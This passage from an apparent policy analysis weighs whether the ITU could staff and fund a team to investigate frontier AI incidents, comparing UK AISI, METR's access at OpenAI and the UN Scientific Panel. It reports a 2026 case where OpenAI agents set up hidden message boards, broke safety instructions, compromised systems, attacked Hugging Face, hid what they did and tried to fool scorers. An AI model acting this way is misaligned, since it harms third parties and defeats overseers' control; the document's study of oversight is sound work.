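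### Staff and money

The ITU is fairly small. Its *Progress Report on the Implementation of the Human Resources Transformation Plan* (2026) states that 15 employees, about 2.5% of regular staff, left in 2025 under a voluntary separation programme, which implies a regular staff of about 600. Between the start of 2025 and February 2026, the ITU created 12 regular posts and another 20 funded from outside its regular budget. A new team of ten would need almost as many regular posts as the whole organisation created in those 14 months.

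Its budget is not growing much either. The ITU spent CHF 156 million in 2025. Its *Draft Financial Plan for 2028-2031* (2026), which the secretariat prepared in March, put the four-year total at about CHF 647 million, or CHF 162 million a year. The Doha conference approved the financial plan, according to InfoCom's *Η ITU θέτει προτεραιότητες για AI και ανθεκτικά δίκτυα* (2026), though delegates may have changed some of the figures.

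More than three-quarters of the ITU's income comes from fixed contributions by members. Each government chooses how many "contributory units" to pay, and the price of a unit has been CHF 318,000 since 2006, although consumer prices in Geneva have risen by 10.5%. Before the Doha conference, the Secretary-General indicated that it would receive no proposal to raise the price. The ITU expects any change in how the price is set to take effect from 2032. Under the draft plan, the secretariat would have to make "a moderate reduction" in staff to stay within its income.

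The draft plan also leaves out the stable AI funding that the secretariat wanted to include. The ITU pays for most of its AI work with voluntary contributions and one-off savings from other budgets.

The closest the ITU came to recruiting for AI work in 2026 was a request to spend CHF 1 million of the previous year's surplus on 18 consultants and short-term staff for AI for Good. The ITU's *Allocations of Savings Achieved in 2025 Budget Implementation* (2026) lists their tasks as publicity, fundraising, the online platform, a database of standards, and competitions. None of these tasks involves testing a model, and the budget is about CHF 56,000 per person for work spread over two years. In the same document, the secretariat asked for CHF 2.5 million to fund further staff departures, partly to change the mix of skills.

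### Pay and recruitment

The ITU follows the UN's common pay scales, which depend on grade and place of work. In Geneva, an experienced specialist at grade P-4 takes home roughly $150,000 to $200,000 a year, including the cost-of-living supplement.

This compares quite well with UK AISI, which in 2025 advertised technical jobs at between about £65,000 and £145,000. After income tax and national insurance, someone on the top figure would keep about £89,000, or roughly $120,000. Geneva is expensive, but an engineer could plausibly be better off at the ITU than at UK AISI, one of the leading government testers of frontier models.

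Neither the ITU nor UK AISI can match the pay at frontier laboratories, which in 2025 commonly advertised salaries above $300,000 for research engineers and offered shares that could add as much again. UK AISI has still hired senior people from the laboratories, including Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who had led governance work at OpenAI. It offers them early access to unreleased models and direct contact with ministers. The British government also pays technical staff an allowance that can exceed their ordinary civil service salary. The ITU could not easily pay such an allowance to AI engineers alone, because it shares its pay system with other UN agencies.

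UK AISI's greater advantage is its size. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and an annual budget of about £66 million (around CHF 70 million), nearly half what the ITU spent that year on all its work.

The ITU receives about 110 applications for each fixed-term post, but that average covers every kind of job, from accountants to satellite engineers. It must also recruit from as wide a range of countries as possible, and its regular staff have 114 nationalities. Recruiting this widely would make an incident team more credible with governments that have no AI industry, but it would also make the team harder to assemble, because people who have tested frontier models are concentrated in a few companies and institutes in a handful of countries.

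Hiring would probably take most of a year. The UN Secretariat aims to choose a candidate within 120 days of advertising a post, but often misses that target. The chosen candidate then has to give notice and move to Geneva. The ITU is revising its own recruitment process to make it faster, and plans to measure how long each appointment takes. In its human resources plan for the next two years, the ITU (2026) lists AI among the critical skills it needs and describes the labour market as highly competitive.

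Consultants could start sooner. The ITU is preparing a new policy with a single fee scale and rosters of approved specialists whom managers could call on directly. A toxicologist on such a roster could review a chat log within days. Governments can also lend staff. In February 2026, the ITU had nine people on loan and eight more whose posts donors paid for. But a government that lends an engineer would normally expect that person back, and probably would not want them to investigate one of its own companies.

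### What a team of ten would cost

Ten people could cover most of the skills an investigation needs. One possible team would have four engineers who can read transcripts and check AI tools, two who build secure test environments, a computer forensics specialist, a biologist or toxicologist, a statistician who compares models with human experts, and a leader who deals with governments and police.

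The table below estimates the annual cost. Dividing the ITU's 2025 spending by its roughly 600 regular staff gives CHF 260,000 per person, which probably overstates salaries and benefits because the total also covers buildings, meetings and translation. The computing figure is the $400,000 in model credits that the OpenAI investigation used. The conversion assumes 0.80 francs to the dollar.

| Item | Assumption | CHF a year |
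|---|---|---|
| Ten staff | 260,000 each | 2.60 million |
| Model credits for investigations | Two a year at $400,000 | 0.64 million |
| Model credits for practice and testing | The same as one investigation | 0.32 million |
| Security, travel and outside specialists | A rough guess | 0.50 million |
| Total | | 4.06 million |

The guess for security could easily be too low. An investigation team would hold developers' confidential logs. The ITU is rebuilding part of its headquarters and plans for staff to share desks in the two remaining buildings. By February 2026, about three-quarters of the staff required to take the ITU's basic cybersecurity course had completed it. The team would need its own rooms and systems, and stricter rules.

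The estimate also leaves out large experiments, such as retraining a model to find the cause of its behaviour or paying human experts to attempt the same tasks as a model. UK AISI's budget gives a rough idea of how much these could add. It works out at about £660,000 for each of 100 technical staff, although that includes research grants, support staff and computing. At that rate, ten specialists at the ITU would cost about CHF 7 million a year.

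The ITU could in principle afford even the higher figure. CHF 4.06 million a year would take up about 2.5% of the draft financial plan, and CHF 7 million about 4.3%. If member states had let the contributory unit rise with prices in Geneva, the ITU would have had an extra CHF 54.6 million over the four years, more than three times the cost of the cheaper team, but they chose not to. The secretariat already has more work than it can pay for, including over CHF 15 million of work that resolutions from three recent world conferences created without funding.

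Voluntary contributions are the most realistic source of money before 2032. In 2025 the ITU received about CHF 24.5 million of them, including CHF 7.3 million from member states and CHF 4.3 million from companies and other sector members (ITU, 2026). If the 22 governments whose leaders signed September's call for control of frontier AI split the cost of the cheaper team equally, each would pay about CHF 185,000 a year. But the United States and China, which did not sign, might think the team worked for its sponsors. Donations from frontier developers would be worse, because the team would depend on the companies it had to judge.

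### Whether hiring would work

The ITU's radio engineers are the best evidence that it could build a specialist team. Before a country starts using a satellite network, it files the technical details with the ITU, and engineers in the Radiocommunication Bureau check them against the rules. Few people know this work well, yet the ITU has hired and kept some of them for decades. In December 2025 it honoured 210 staff members who had served more than 20 years.

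The three-person OpenAI investigation also shows that a team can be small. Ten equally skilled people could do at least as much if they had the same tools and an equally cooperative developer.

But the radio engineers have a steady supply of work, and the people they serve help to pay for it. Fees for satellite filings brought in about CHF 16 million in 2024–25, and the ITU expects them to rise to CHF 25 million by 2030–31. An AI team would have neither steady work nor fees. If a team of ten carried out two investigations a year, each needing five people for two months, the investigations would take up 20 of its 120 person-months, leaving five-sixths of its time for other work. It could usefully help write standards, train officials in developing countries or test models, but good investigators might not stay long in a job where they rarely investigated anything.

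The satellite team has steady work but is still short of staff. The wait for a filing has grown to about 14 months, and the ITU asked for CHF 1 million to hire temporary staff and bring it back to about four. It also warned that relying on a single person for some of the Bureau's internal work creates risks. The AI team described above would have the same weakness, with one toxicologist and one forensics specialist. If either left just before an incident, the ITU might not replace them until months after governments needed an answer. A 14-month delay is a nuisance for a satellite operator, but it would make an assessment of stolen model weights useless.

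AI skills also go out of date faster than knowledge of radio rules. An engineer who learned in early 2025 to score models on question sets would have known little about reading millions of tokens of transcript from agents trying to fool their scorer. Keeping up requires regular practice on new models, and the ITU spends little on training. Its training budget is 0.3% of staff costs, against a target of 3%, although it also uses free courses and its own staff as teachers. In 2025, only 21 employees received individual specialised or technical training.

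Experts need access to models to practise, and access is where the ITU is weakest. UK AISI tests models before their release because developers let it. The ITU could buy ordinary access to the same products, but the safety filters would be on. Developers have less reason to open their systems to an agency whose 194 member states include rivals of the country they operate in.

A team in Geneva could learn a good deal from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The team could remove the safeguards from one, give it tools, and practise finding out why it misbehaved, without asking permission. The ITU already runs an AI for Good Sandbox, which gives researchers computing power, data and models, although it is meant for building useful applications. Practising on open models would teach the team to read transcripts and build isolated test environments, but would not prepare them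 to work with a developer's internal monitoring or training records, or with the most capable closed models, which are often the ones governments worry about.

A smaller team seems a better use of the money. Three permanent specialists, with enough model credits for one investigation a year, would cost about CHF 1.1 million, roughly what the secretariat requested for the 18 AI for Good workers. They could read a report by METR or a developer, ask for missing evidence, and tell member states which conclusions were well supported. They could also keep a roster of toxicologists and forensics specialists up to date. Reviewing reports of less serious cases and advising the study groups on testing would give them enough work between incidents.

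Three people could not investigate a developer that refused to cooperate, or check a long technical report in a day. They would also be hard to replace, so the ITU would need to recruit a successor before anyone left. But it could probably find three good people at UN salaries, especially if it let them spend part of each year working at an institute that tests frontier models.

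## Relying on outside institutes, companies and UN bodies

A few specialists in Geneva could question an investigation, but the ITU would need outsiders to carry it out. These outsiders might come from government institutes, private evaluators, AI companies or other parts of the UN. International organisations often work this way, and the ITU has done so in radio and cybersecurity. With AI, finding experts may be easier than getting them access to the evidence, which is usually on a developer's servers.

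### Ways to borrow expertise

The ITU could start with the specialist rosters it already plans for consultants, provided it settled confidentiality and conflicts of interest before an incident. But people on a roster have other jobs. If each toxicologist independently had a 30% chance of being free in a given week, the ITU would need nine of them to have a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.7^9 is about 96%). People who can read AI agents' transcripts would be harder to get, because a serious incident would make all of them busy at once.

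Staff on loan would work at the ITU every day, and an engineer from an AI security institute would bring up-to-date skills and contacts at that institute. The ITU could borrow from several countries and keep engineers off cases involving their own country. However, most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so this rule would often exclude the people who know the model best.

The ITU could also hire evaluators, such as METR to review a developer's account of an incident or a cybersecurity firm to examine a victim's servers. A contract can set a deadline, require the evaluator to disclose financial ties and give the ITU the right to publish. But it can't give the evaluator access to a developer's records unless the developer signs too. METR's staff were able to work at OpenAI because OpenAI agreed to it, and they would still have needed that agreement if the ITU had hired them.

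Designated laboratories would be a more formal arrangement. Governments would nominate institutes, and the ITU or another body would test their competence, for instance by counting how many known examples of deception they found in a set of transcripts. Approved institutes would then examine evidence and test models whenever an incident occurred.

The ITU could relay reports and warnings while another body judged them, much as it helps deliver storm warnings that meteorologists write. It would then need only enough knowledge of AI to pass on a finding accurately and answer simple questions about it.

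### How this has worked in other fields

The ITU already relies on others' measurements when it handles some cases of radio interference. When someone jams a satellite, the affected country can ask the ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau for help, and the Bureau can turn to government-run monitoring stations, such as Germany's at Leeheim. A station can estimate where the jamming comes from by comparing how the same signal arrives through two neighbouring satellites. National engineers have the equipment and most of the practical knowledge, but the Bureau's engineers can understand the results.

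In 2024 several European countries complained of interference with their satellites. The Radio Regulations Board concluded from location measurements that the interference came from stations in areas including Moscow and Kaliningrad, and called on Russia to stop. The Board had no power to make Russia comply, but it could reach a finding without Russia's help because anyone with suitable antennas can measure a radio signal.

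In its cybersecurity work, the ITU relied on companies. In 2008 it began working with the International Multilateral Partnership Against Cyber Threats (IMPACT), a centre in Malaysia that gave ITU member states warnings, training and help setting up national response teams. Much of the centre's knowledge of threats came from security firms.

In 2012 the ITU asked one of these firms, Russia's Kaspersky Lab, to look for a program that was deleting data from computers in the Middle East. Kaspersky's researchers instead found a large spying program, which they called Flame, and the ITU warned governments through the IMPACT network of more than 140 countries. The Washington Post later reported, citing Western officials, that the United States and Israel had developed Flame.

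Kaspersky, a Russian company working at the ITU's request, had exposed what was apparently an American and Israeli operation. Governments had reason to ask about the company's motives, but they did not have to trust it, because researchers elsewhere had copies of the program. A laboratory in Budapest published its own analysis at about the same time. In the Hugging Face case, other investigators could have checked the victim's logs, but only OpenAI could supply the agents' reasoning.

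The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses outside laboratories but keeps more expertise of its own. Its inspectors wipe surfaces in nuclear facilities with cotton cloths, which pick up tiny particles of uranium or plutonium. The IAEA sends the samples to its own laboratory near Vienna and to laboratories in member states, under codes that hide their origin. The laboratories provide precise measurements, and IAEA staff, who know which facility each sample came from and what the operator had declared, compare the results.

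An AI transcript would be hard to disguise in this way, since a specialist could probably recognise the developer's tools and the model's habits. The ITU could still borrow the practice of sending the same evidence to two laboratories. Suppose one institute finds 40 episodes of deception in a set of transcripts, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second found half of the first one's episodes, so if the two worked independently, its 30 are probably about half of the total, which would be about 60. Together they found 50, which leaves about ten that both missed.

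An officer with little knowledge of AI could do that sum. But if both institutes had searched with the same AI model, they would tend to overlook the same episodes, and the estimate would be too low.

### The terms of METR's access

The ITU would therefore have to negotiate access to evidence as well as find people to read it. The investigation at OpenAI by METR and Redwood researchers shows the kind of outside access a developer may accept when no law requires it.

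OpenAI first offered the researchers two days, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July, and invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data. Wijk and colleagues describe the company's staff as forthcoming and the exercise as an excellent precedent, but OpenAI decided whether to grant each extension.

The company also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access that day to Artifactory, the internal software store that the agents turned into a message board. The period ended on the day of the final meaningful attack on Hugging Face. The researchers had no mandate to check the claim about 26 June. OpenAI has said publicly that its agents were using unauthorised message boards during training from May, and that they kept compromising the company's own systems after 13 July. An assessor applying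 the criteria of Gomez and colleagues would want to examine what happened before 26 June and after 13 July, because the criteria include whether an incident is part of a pattern.

Six of the seven agreed questions were close to ones METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed. A company might like that question because it can shift some blame to the test's creators, but it was still worth asking, since the impossible tasks turned out to matter.

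OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The researchers' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some of the context on how the main model was trained and used. The agreement let the researchers say whether they thought anything important was missing, and they wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI's comments.

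METR's work depends on good relations with developers, and Wijk and colleagues knew that a difficult experience might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They say this pressure affected some of their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

Critics in online discussions of the report went further, arguing that no other industry would call such an investigation independent, because OpenAI controlled its scope and could refuse access next time. In their view, the company got credit for outside scrutiny it hadn't really accepted. Some wanted investigators to have the powers of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes.

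The critics are right about who had control. Yet the published report contains much that embarrasses OpenAI, and readers can allow for the restrictions because the researchers described them. The comparison with air crashes is also useful to the ITU because it shows that an investigator can use a company's knowledge without needing its permission. The US National Transportation Safety Board relies on manufacturers too, and asks them to send engineers who know the aircraft. But it directs the investigation, can demand documents and keeps the companies out of its analysis.

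The table below lists what the ITU, or a body working with it, could ask developers to accept before an incident.

| Term at OpenAI | Effect on the investigation | Term to agree in advance |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI set the dates | The researchers left out earlier message boards and later break-ins | Investigators may follow the evidence outside the initial dates |
| OpenAI selected the data | The first transcripts covered a minority of the agents' activity | The developer keeps all records, and investigators check that they are complete |
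| OpenAI had shut down and encrypted the main model | The researchers could not rerun it | The developer keeps a secure copy for supervised tests |
| The agreement excluded the causes in training | The researchers could not say why the behaviour arose | A second stage covers causes and planned fixes |
| OpenAI could remove non-public information | The public saw only some of the quoted reasoning | A referee settles disputes, and cleared officials can read the full text |

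Developers might accept some of these terms from one trusted institute, but they would be less willing to let the ITU, with its 194 member states, decide who counts as a cleared official. The ITU could not compel them to accept the terms, which would bind a developer only by contract or through its own country's law.

The ITU has contacts inside companies through its AI for Good Global Commission, whose members include company executives. In an emergency, they could get a question to the right engineer within hours. But they would be a poor choice to help judge an incident, because their companies may develop AI, invest in it or depend on it, and an executive has a duty to protect the employer. If the ITU took up incident work, it would need a rule keeping Commission members out of decisions about incidents, and probably another requiring staff to record what the companies told them.

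### The American hold on British testing

Even when a developer is willing to share its models, its government may object. UK AISI, which would be an obvious choice as a designated laboratory, lost early access to new American models in September 2026.

On 24 September, Reuters' *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* relayed a report by the news site Politico, whose two sources said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from British testers until US officials had reviewed them. The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing them with partners. A British official confirmed the request, according to Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Neither account mentions a legal order.

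Access had already begun to weaken. Bloomberg had previously reported that Anthropic did not share the latest version of its Mythos model with UK AISI and gave no explanation. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), the withholding reported in late September was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

The policy changed again on 11 October. Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* relayed a report in Britain's Telegraph that American developers could again give UK AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute would be able to test the latest models. When Bloomberg asked how long this would last, he replied that countries relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed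 about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

Seventeen days passed between the first report of the request and the report of its reversal, longer than the 15 days that European and Californian law allow for most incident reports. If an unreleased American model had caused a serious incident in that time, an ITU that relied on UK AISI might have had no laboratory able to test it. UK AISI could presumably have kept working on models already public.

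The British institute is the best-funded government body of its kind, and Britain is a close American ally. Narayan credited the reversal to his government's conversations with American officials and a summit involving King Charles III. The ITU could not easily lobby in the same way, and Washington would have more reason to hesitate over an agency that also answers to China and Russia.

More laboratories would not fully solve the problem of access. The ITU could designate institutes in Britain, Japan and Singapore, but a single American request could cut all of them off from new American models. The US government's own testing centre could fill the gap, but other countries would then depend on an American finding about an American company. The same problem would arise if Chinese institutes tested Chinese models. A network of national laboratories might end up with each country testing its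 own developers and sending the results to the ITU. Even that would be better than no results, particularly if the laboratories reported what they had tested, in which environment and by what method.

### What the Scientific Panel concluded

The UN already has a group that can interpret an AI incident, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 and approved its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against (Euronews, *UN creates first global AI safety panel*, 2026), while China, Russia and the United States' European allies voted in favour.

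The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face case, on 21 September. The brief defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. In the Panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, names three conditions that could lead to loss of control: a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He says all three were present in a real system that summer.

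The Panel identifies OpenAI's neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate cause. Failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response all contributed, according to passages from the brief in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. The members are more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. They don't predict a severe loss of control, but they reject the idea that stopping this incident shows people can control more capable agents.

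The brief does part of an international assessor's job by offering causes, considering whether something worse could happen and treating the matter as one that may concern other countries. With the Panel in place, the ITU could forward an incident to the Panel's members and let them explain it.

But the Panel commented about ten weeks after the last attack on Hugging Face, and nearly four weeks after Wijk and colleagues had published. The brief's counts of agents and messages match theirs, which suggests that the Panel drew heavily on their investigation and OpenAI's account. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, then encouraged experts from laboratories and AI safety institutes to engage further with the Panel, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. A scientific panel can weigh published evidence, but it would need different powers to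 obtain evidence that a developer had kept private.

### Whether the incidents need new expertise

People disagree about what kind of failure the 2026 incidents were, and the answer affects how well suited the ITU would be to judge them. AI researcher Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, has argued that they mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risks. If he is right, an assessor chiefly needs people who understand network isolation, passwords and monitoring. The ITU's Study Group 17 has delegates with that background, and national cybersecurity agencies have many more such people. If the Panel's graver concern is justified, the assessor also needs people who can find out what an agent was trying to do and how training led to it, and those people are scarce.

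The evidence partly supports both views. Better isolation would probably have kept the agents away from Hugging Face, but it would not have made them less willing to take part in something that many of them had recognised as out of scope. A cybersecurity specialist could explain how the agents got out. Investigators would still have to study the model to judge whether similar agents would try again by another route.

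About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, called for an international body in an open letter on 13 October, according to Reuters' *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The body would set standards for containing AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry of significant security incidents, which would eventually be public. Until better arrangements exist, the scientists want developers to keep frontier models physically separate from outside networks and under independent oversight.

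The signatories also call some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. One can therefore accept their proposal without believing the agents were close to escaping human control. However, their letter is not wholly independent support for the Panel's view, because Bengio co-chairs the Panel.

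Two of the proposed tasks, writing a containment standard and keeping an incident registry, are close to the ITU's existing work. Its study groups could help write the standard, though not necessarily quickly, and its secretariat already maintains databases. The difficult part of the registry would be deciding which incidents are significant. Listing every report would avoid that judgement, but governments would then have to pick out the serious cases themselves.

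Not everyone accepts that a new international arrangement is necessary. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commissioner responsible for technology, told Reuters that the EU's AI Act is sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. The Act may give the EU enough power over companies that sell there, but it doesn't help a government in Africa or the Pacific that wants to know whether an AI agent has entered its systems. The Act's definition of a serious incident also omits near misses.

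### The case for a new body

The declaration that Finland and Norway launched in September is more cautious than some accounts suggest. The 22 leaders said that AI must remain under human direction, insight and control. In the passage that Guterres quoted, they call on states to "build on existing international mechanisms" and to "explore creating" an institution. The existing mechanisms could include the ITU, while the new institution would take on tasks the ITU doesn't have, such as verification. A government could therefore sign the declaration and still want the ITU to handle alerts.

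Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, makes a stronger case against relying on existing institutions. He argues that the UN has worked almost entirely on how countries receive and use AI, as in the ITU's annual summits, and has no real presence where companies develop, evaluate and release frontier models. He says no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work, no arrangement exists for evaluating training runs, and nobody has built shared infrastructure for reporting incidents across borders.

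His claim about staff fits everything known about the ITU. The Scientific Panel is a partial exception, since its members have the knowledge but don't work inside laboratories. The UN's other new forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, has no such function either. The UN describes it as a place to share practices and "not a regulatory or enforcement body".

Accascina proposes starting with a small UN evaluation unit rather than a new agency. He would build it from existing UN assets, such as the International Computing Centre, and invite developers to extend to it their voluntary agreements with Britain and the United States. He thinks they would accept because a UN test would reassure customers and governments that don't trust Washington or London. The computing centre provides servers and technical services to UN organisations, so it might be able to supply secure premises. But the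 unit would still have to compete with other employers for people who can test frontier models.

The dispute over UK AISI, which arose after Accascina wrote, weakens his argument about developers' motives. OpenAI and Anthropic may well want a credential that the whole world recognises, but in September the US government asked them to withhold models from UK AISI, the institute with the longest experience of testing them. Accascina acknowledges that neither the United States nor China shows much interest in opening its laboratories, but replies that the same was true of nuclear facilities in 1953, four years before the IAEA began work.

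The IAEA is a less encouraging precedent on inspection. It opened in 1957, but its inspectors gained broad access only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. The treaty requires inspections in countries without nuclear weapons, while the United States and Russia accept them only at civilian sites they have offered voluntarily. An AI inspectorate would have to start with the countries where frontier developers are based, which are the equivalent of the nuclear powers. Nuclear inspectors can also weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, whereas researchers are still working out how to measure what a model can do.

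American opposition is therefore the biggest obstacle to a new body with a right of access. President Trump called worldwide AI regulation a "globalist scheme" in September, and his government had already voted against the Scientific Panel, which has no power over any company. His position on domestic rules may be shifting. On 9 October his new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. If that becomes an effective requirement, the US government will hold the reports other countries most want to see and decide whether to share them.

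### The reply from the ITU's side

Supporters of a role for the ITU can accept much of this criticism and still argue that governments should use it, and their best argument is its reach. The Finnish and Norwegian declaration has 22 signatories, and 34 countries are represented in the scientists' letter. The ITU has 194 member states, including the United States and China, and a relationship with the telecommunications ministry or regulator in most of them. If an agent were moving through networks in several regions, those contacts could matter more than another expert opinion.

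They can also claim that the ITU is neutral enough for rival governments to use. Business News This Week reports that Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, won re-election as Secretary-General in November with 164 of 173 votes. Members also agreed by consensus on the Doha priorities, including the one on AI, about two months after Trump dismissed global regulation. Governments might approve a narrow technical task for the ITU even if they would reject a new institution with "governance" in its title.

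A new organisation would need a treaty or resolution, a budget, a headquarters and staff before it could start work. The ITU already has legal status and a secretariat with translators and round-the-clock experience of dealing with governments in dispute over satellites. A relay desk there could probably start within months if the Council approved it and donors paid, and it could later pass its records to a new agency.

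The ITU's neutrality is a good reason to let it pass on other bodies' findings, but a weaker reason to let it judge incidents, because governments would still care who produced those findings. If the ITU forwarded a report by UK AISI on a Chinese model, Beijing would look at who had written it, and Washington would do the same with a Chinese laboratory's report on an American model. The ITU could ask two institutes from rival countries to examine the same evidence, but only if the developer and its government gave both of them access.

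The ITU could at least make clear where each judgement came from. An entry in an incident registry could give the developer's account, the names of any outside investigators, who chose the period they examined, what they asked for but did not receive, and whether the developer edited the result. An ITU officer could fill in most of those fields by asking questions. In the Hugging Face case, a government in a country with no AI institute would have learned from the entry that three outsiders had seen over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board, and that nobody outside OpenAI had examined the company's safeguards.
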